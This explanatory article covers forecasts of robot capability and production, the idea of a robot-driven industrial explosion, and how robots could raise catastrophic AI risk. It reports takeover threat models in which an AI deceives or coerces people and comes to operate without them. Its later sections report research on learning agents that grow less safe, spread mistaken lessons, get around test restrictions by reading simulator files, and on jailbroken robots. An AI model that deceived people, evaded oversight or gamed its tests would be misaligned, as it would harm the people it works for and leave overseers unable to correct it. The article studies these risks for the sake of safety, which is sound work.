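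François Candelon and Pierre Asséo expect robots to spread task by task. They estimate that robots will handle parts on assembly lines within three years, restock shelves and serve customers within five, and give general help at home within 10 to 15 (between 2036 and 2041). They think robots' balance has improved much faster than their ability to turn what they see into a good grasp, but that their hands are now starting to improve too.

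Others are more doubtful. Researchers who spoke to MIT Technology Review in October 2026 thought general-purpose humanoids were still far off because robots lack data and reliability. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he says it may improve markedly. In December 2025 Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of the robotics company Weave, compared humanoids to Apple's Newton, a handheld computer that failed because the technology was not ready. Weave's own robot folds customers' laundry, so he was criticizing the promises about humanoids rather than robots in general.

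### Why the forecasts differ

Much of the disagreement is about whether progress in language models will carry over to robots. Gajewski's argument is strongest on planning, where language models are already good. His forecast also needs robots to become reliably dexterous, which may take more than better reasoning. Building a robot requires driving many small screws and connecting many cables, and Xu and colleagues' robot still often failed with screws after practice. Language models scored well on many simulated household tasks but never got laundry into the washing machine. The survey's mathematics result also suggests that reasoning ability may not carry over to physical work, since AI became superb at proofs years before it could wire a house.

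Forecasters also differ over how fast reliability will rise. In 1999 Moravec reported that customers rejected mobile robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs, but would forgive a breakdown after six good months. A robot that does 200 tasks a day, five days a week, does about 26,000 in six months, so failing only once means a success rate of about 99.996%. A robot that succeeds 98% of the time would fail about 520 times in the same period.

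The failure rate has to halve about nine times to fall from 520 failures to one. If it halves every two months, that takes 18 months, which would fit Gajewski's forecast. If it halves once a year, it takes nine years, close to the early end of Candelon and Asséo's range for the home. The fleet that practised packing phones halved its failure rate more than three times in less than a day, but only on one task in a fixed setting, and later halvings are usually slower because the remaining failures are rarer. Waymo needed about 14 years to show that it could beat the average driver.

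The growth of robot fleets matters too, because larger fleets collect more experience. Brooks cites a humanoid company's chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, or about 13 million robots. Starting from 10,000 working robots, the number would have to grow about sixfold every year for four years. SpaceX's total number of Falcon 9 launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks considers very fast for a complex technology. At that rate, reaching 13 million robots would take 22 years. Even if the fleet doubled every year, it would take a little over ten years.

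Robot fleets could grow before the robots are fully ready, because people can operate them remotely when a task is too hard for them. Some companies already pay workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery vehicles, and the same arrangement could pay for robots while they learn. A Californian robotics boss cited by Hindustan Times thinks 10,000 robots could gather training data much faster than YouTube gains content, but they would record fewer hours. In one hour they could record at most 10,000 hours of data, while YouTube's users upload about 30,000 hours of video, based on its long-standing figure of 500 hours a minute. The robots' recordings might still be more useful, because they include the motor commands.

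## What human-level robots would change for catastrophic risk

AI systems depend on people to build and repair the power stations, chip plants and data centres they run on, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working. Robots that could do all of this work would remove that protection.

### Why AI still needs people

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, defined "self-sufficient AI" in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as a population of AI systems, with all their supporting machinery, that could keep making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings to keep the existing chips running. For the population to grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the chips and build new power stations.

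The argument that robots raise the risk of catastrophe combines four claims: AI currently can't survive without human labor, robots could learn to do that labor, companies would build enough of them, and an AI that controlled them might turn against people.

Few people dispute that AI now depends on human labor. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee agree that sustaining today's AI systems probably takes tens of millions of people, though this is a guess because nobody has counted them.

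The claim that an AI might turn against people needs separate evidence. RAND researcher Michael Vermeer studied how AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that an AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to get people's help while hiding its plans, and the ability to keep operating without human support. Robots would help it keep operating and might help it control physical systems, but they would not give it the goal of causing extinction.

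### Whether robots could do all the work

Cotra thinks that software holds humanoids back more than their bodies do. Lee doubts that their hands are good enough and is even more concerned about repairs. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor can't replace a worker, however clever it is.

Lee also points out that much know-how exists only in people's heads. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this work, and that future systems may learn unfamiliar jobs by reading, experimenting and doing them badly at first. Her reply assumes that these systems can learn nearly as well as humans. A robot that needs hundreds of hours of practice can learn a plant's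 routine jobs, but it would get almost no practice at handling a fault that happens once a year.

They also disagree about how much a few unautomated tasks would matter. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. That works if people can move to where the remaining tasks are. But Lee's examples are jobs at scattered sites, such as working at a particular mine in Chile or climbing a telephone pole to replace a cable. Even if robots did 99% of each job, somebody would have to be at each site to do the last 1%.

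### The industrial explosion

Robots could multiply very quickly if they built other robots. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought analyzed this possibility, which they called an "industrial explosion". In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three stages: AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines copy themselves, and finally machines build things with atomic precision.

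Human workers could start the process before robots are good enough. Luisa Rodriguez describes a scenario imagined by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in which AI coaches unskilled people through construction work by phone.

Davidson and Hadshar estimated that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with current technology. They expected this to speed up because of Wright's law, the tendency of a product's cost to fall by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If robots get cheaper to make, a given number of robots can make the next batch sooner. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for robot factories copying themselves in as little as a week, but that means extrapolating Wright's law far beyond anything industry has achieved.

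Binder used a different method and got a similar doubling time of about a year. He started with the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. He assumed that robots and computers do all the work but that production methods stay as they were in 2017. He then used the mathematician John von Neumann's method to calculate how fast such an economy could grow by reinvesting its output. When he allowed for construction delays, the economy doubled in well under two years.

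Growth is much slower now because a new factory is of little use without workers to staff it. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An economy that could manufacture its workers could reinvest far more of its output.

If the world had a million capable robots and their number kept doubling, there would be about eight billion, or roughly one per person, after 13 doublings (2¹³ = 8,192).

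| Doubling time | Time from 1 million to 8 billion robots |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 26 years |
| 1 year | 13 years |
| 6 months | 6.5 years |
| 1 week | 13 weeks |

Growth like this looks modest for a long time. With yearly doubling, there would be only about 90 million robots halfway through the 13 years, and about half of the eight billion would be built in the final year. The growth also depends on how long the robots last, because if each one wore out after a year, it would have to help build two others before then for the total to double.

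Binder's yearly doubling applies to an economy that is already automated. In his model of the transition, total production takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four.

His argument also assumes an AI that can do any remote job a person can, including work that needs real-time control and spatial reasoning. He thinks such an AI could operate robots well with existing hardware, because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. This inference is reasonable, but in Positronic's test, people were four times slower working through a robot arm than with their bare hands.

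Slowness alone might not stop companies from buying robots. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. At a quarter of a person's speed, it would take about 24 weeks. The calculation leaves out breakdowns and human help, which would lengthen that time.

### Factories, parts and prices

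Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but they warn against extending that trend because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

They then asked what would happen if, at the end of 2027, robots suddenly became useful enough to create enormous demand. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Planetary reducers are one of the main types. The world makes about 3 million of them a year and a humanoid needs about six, so even if every one went into a humanoid, there would be enough for only 500,000 robots a year.

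Suppliers could expand, since reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. At a steady 10 million a year, building eight billion humanoids would take 800 years, so an industrial explosion depends on production continuing to accelerate. Their estimate leaves out robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only after companies have deployed many capable robots.

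The reducer shortage also shows a weakness in Binder's method. A part can account for a tiny share of an economy's spending and still delay production if factories can't quickly make more of it. Binder's tables would show that reducers are cheap but not how long factories would need to make more of them.

Falling prices suggest that manufacturers are learning quickly, but the 72% fall in Unitree's average price between 2023 and 2025 exaggerates this. The average fell partly because customers bought a smaller robot. Unitree's first model, the full-size H1, cost 650,000 yuan, and the company launched the much cheaper G1 a year later (Gasgoo, *Humanoid Robots*). The G1 is the size of a child and sells for $13,500 (Crowe, 2026, *Unitree shares down 53% from IPO debut*). Unitree also sold only 5,632 humanoids over the three years (China Daily, 2026, *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing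 humanoid robot sector*).

The prices of humanoids in Ludovic Righetti's laboratory are a fairer comparison. One of his first cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent now costs about $50,000, according to Hindustan Times. That is a fall of about 14% a year, compared with 47% a year for Unitree's average price.

### Materials, energy and regulation

Binder doesn't expect raw materials to stop the growth, because mining makes up only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing the rest of the economy much. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that avoided fossil fuels would have to build more solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, and would take closer to two years than one to double.

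He thinks regulation would delay robots rather than stop them, because any country that allowed them would soon become much richer than those that didn't. He is probably right that a permanent ban wouldn't hold, but a delay of several years could matter a lot if governments used it well.

Lee's example of sidewalk delivery robots suggests that delays can also happen without an obvious cause. Six years before the debate, he saw robots from the company Starship delivering lunches at a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. They worked well and needed no big hardware breakthrough, but they are still uncommon. He suspects repairs, human help and thin profits slowed their spread.

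### Power for whoever controls the robots

Even obedient robots could be dangerous if they gave a few people too much power. Binder points out that governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which gives citizens some hold over their rulers. A government whose robots ran its factories and fought its wars could ignore its people, as some governments funded by oil already do. If economies doubled every year, a country two years ahead of its rival would also produce four times as much, and could turn much of that output into weapons.

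This danger doesn't require fully self-sufficient AI. A government could still need thousands of engineers but no longer need millions of workers and soldiers, and the smaller group's loyalty would be easier to buy.

### Whether AI research would speed up robotics

AI may soon do most AI research, and Cotra expects this to help robots catch up. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she argues that the resulting systems could learn new skills, including how to operate robots, with orders of magnitude less data. She thinks automating the production of AI would then mostly require making enough robots and putting AI in charge of them.

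Physical trials could slow this down. Suppose a robotics project takes ten weeks, with four spent on thinking and coding and six on trials. If AI made the thinking and coding instantaneous, the project would still take six weeks. If AI also learned as much from a tenth of the trials, the project would take about four days.

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had coding agents (language models that write and run software) do robotics research on real machines. With some human feedback, the agents first built tools to reset the scene and check whether the robot had succeeded. Then, without help, they rewrote the training programs and tested the results. When the task was to push a T-shaped block into place, all three agents succeeded in simulation, but two failed on a real robot.

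More robots helped, but less than proportionally. Going from one robot and agent to eight cut the time for the block task from about five hours to two. In a pin-insertion task, each robot spent a smaller share of its time working as the team grew, because the agents spent longer reading about one another's experiments. Faster models could reduce that idle time, but they can't speed up physical processes such as a block sliding.

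In the research they surveyed for *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found no demonstration of robots that improve their own method of learning so that each round of improvement works better than the last. It is much harder to tell whether a change has helped with a robot than with a program, because measurements are noisy, resetting between trials is slow, and trials can break things.

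AI research will therefore probably speed up robotics, but by less than it speeds up software, unless robots can learn from far fewer trials. Better simulators would also help, by reducing the number of trials needed on physical robots.

### Catastrophes that need no robots

An AI could do enormous harm long before robots could replace people. Binder notes that the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities, which don't require a robot. Vermeer's team considered an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat, though they thought it would be very hard for an AI to kill the isolated communities that survived. Robots would matter most for follow-up attacks on survivors, and would not be necessary for a catastrophe that killed billions but left some people alive.

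An AI could also rely on people after taking power. Cotra thinks an AI might control the world while people still did key physical jobs because it had deceived or forced them. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs no more capable than people could win if they outnumbered us and had more resources. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that an AI that had permanently gained control would have time to keep people working until it had enough robots.

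Slow hardware progress would therefore give people more time to prevent an AI from doing without them, but not necessarily to prevent it from taking control. It would also make some warning signs easier to see, since nobody can build millions of robots without large factories and many reducers. Cotra wants researchers to track how many people AI still needs. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI might need to win over or threaten only that many.

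### Robots that change after their safety tests

A robot that learns from experience poses risks that a robot with a fixed policy doesn't. A company might test a robot in January and find that it slows down near children. If the robot keeps learning and its reward favors speed, it may have stopped doing so by June. *Physical AI* warns that an update can invalidate earlier safety results even if the robot performs its task better, so testers need to check the new policy together with the monitors and emergency controls around it.

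Most humanoids don't yet learn like this on their own. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) says that developers typically train a policy, freeze it and then deploy it. But developers of other robots already retrain policies on data from the field, and in the phone-packing experiment 96 robots received frequent updates while they practised.

The best measurements of how experience affects safety come from language-model agents in simulated homes. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models save lessons from harmless household tasks, then gave them harmful instructions. The share of these instructions that the agents carried out rose by 3 to 12 percentage points across the seven models, including from 24.5% to 36.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

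The researchers think the lessons taught the agents to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. To check that longer prompts weren't the cause, they replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, and DeepSeek's rate returned to 24.5%. However, in 18% to 39% of the household cases they examined, the lessons had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output. Those agents may have been just as likely to attempt harm before the lessons but unable to carry it out. Adding examples of refusals reduced the problem but also made the agents refuse some harmless requests.

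Robots that learn from experience can also retain mistakes. In Wang, Li and colleagues' *SEAR* (2026), agents wrote programs to control robots and saved skills and notes for later tasks. Useful skills helped the agents succeed more often, but they also saved wrong beliefs and carried them into later tasks. The agents did better during practice than in new scenes on a real robot, so a company that relied on practice results could release a robot too early.

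Practice can also make a robot better at pursuing a badly chosen goal, as with the tidying robot that pushes everything under the bed. Some of Wang and colleagues' agents got around the restrictions on what they could see, for example by reading the shapes of objects from the simulator's files instead of working them out from the cameras. That did no harm, but the risk grows when agents write the rewards themselves, as Xiao and colleagues' did. The success check for threading a zip tie used two camera views because a miss could look like a success from a single view.

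Sharing what one robot learns can spread a mistake to all of them. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that robots running the same model can make the same errors at the same time. Suppose an update introduces a dangerous fault in one task out of 10,000. A company that tested the update on 3,000 tasks would have about a 74% chance of seeing no failures (0.9999^3000). If 10,000 robots then did 200 tasks a day each, the fault would appear about 200 times on the first day. The company could send a correction to every robot at once, but only after somebody noticed the problem.

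Waymo's cars failed together in this way during the San Francisco power cut, though the cause was an unusual situation rather than a bad update.

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reviews a wider range of risks from AI with a physical body. Researchers have already shown that attackers can "jailbreak" commercial robots, getting the AI to ignore its safety rules. Several reports describe more injuries at industrial sites after AI-controlled robots arrived, although that doesn't show that the robots' learning caused the increase.

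| Danger | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Attackers jailbreak a robot | Shown on commercial robots |
| Harmless experience makes an agent less safe | Measured in simulated homes |
| An agent passes on a mistaken lesson | Observed in robot-programming agents |
| An agent gets around its test | Observed in simulation |
| A learned update makes a whole fleet dangerous | Projected |
| Robots let a government ignore its citizens | Projected |
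| Robots let AI survive without people | Projected |

Safety rules are mostly written for machines that stay the same after testing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that developers keep a safety case, which links each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions, and update it as new evidence comes in from working robots. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation does mention machines with "self-evolving behaviour", and it requires that people can correct a machine at all times to keep it safe. But Perlo and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify whether this means stepping in while the robot is working or sending it a new model, or who should do it.
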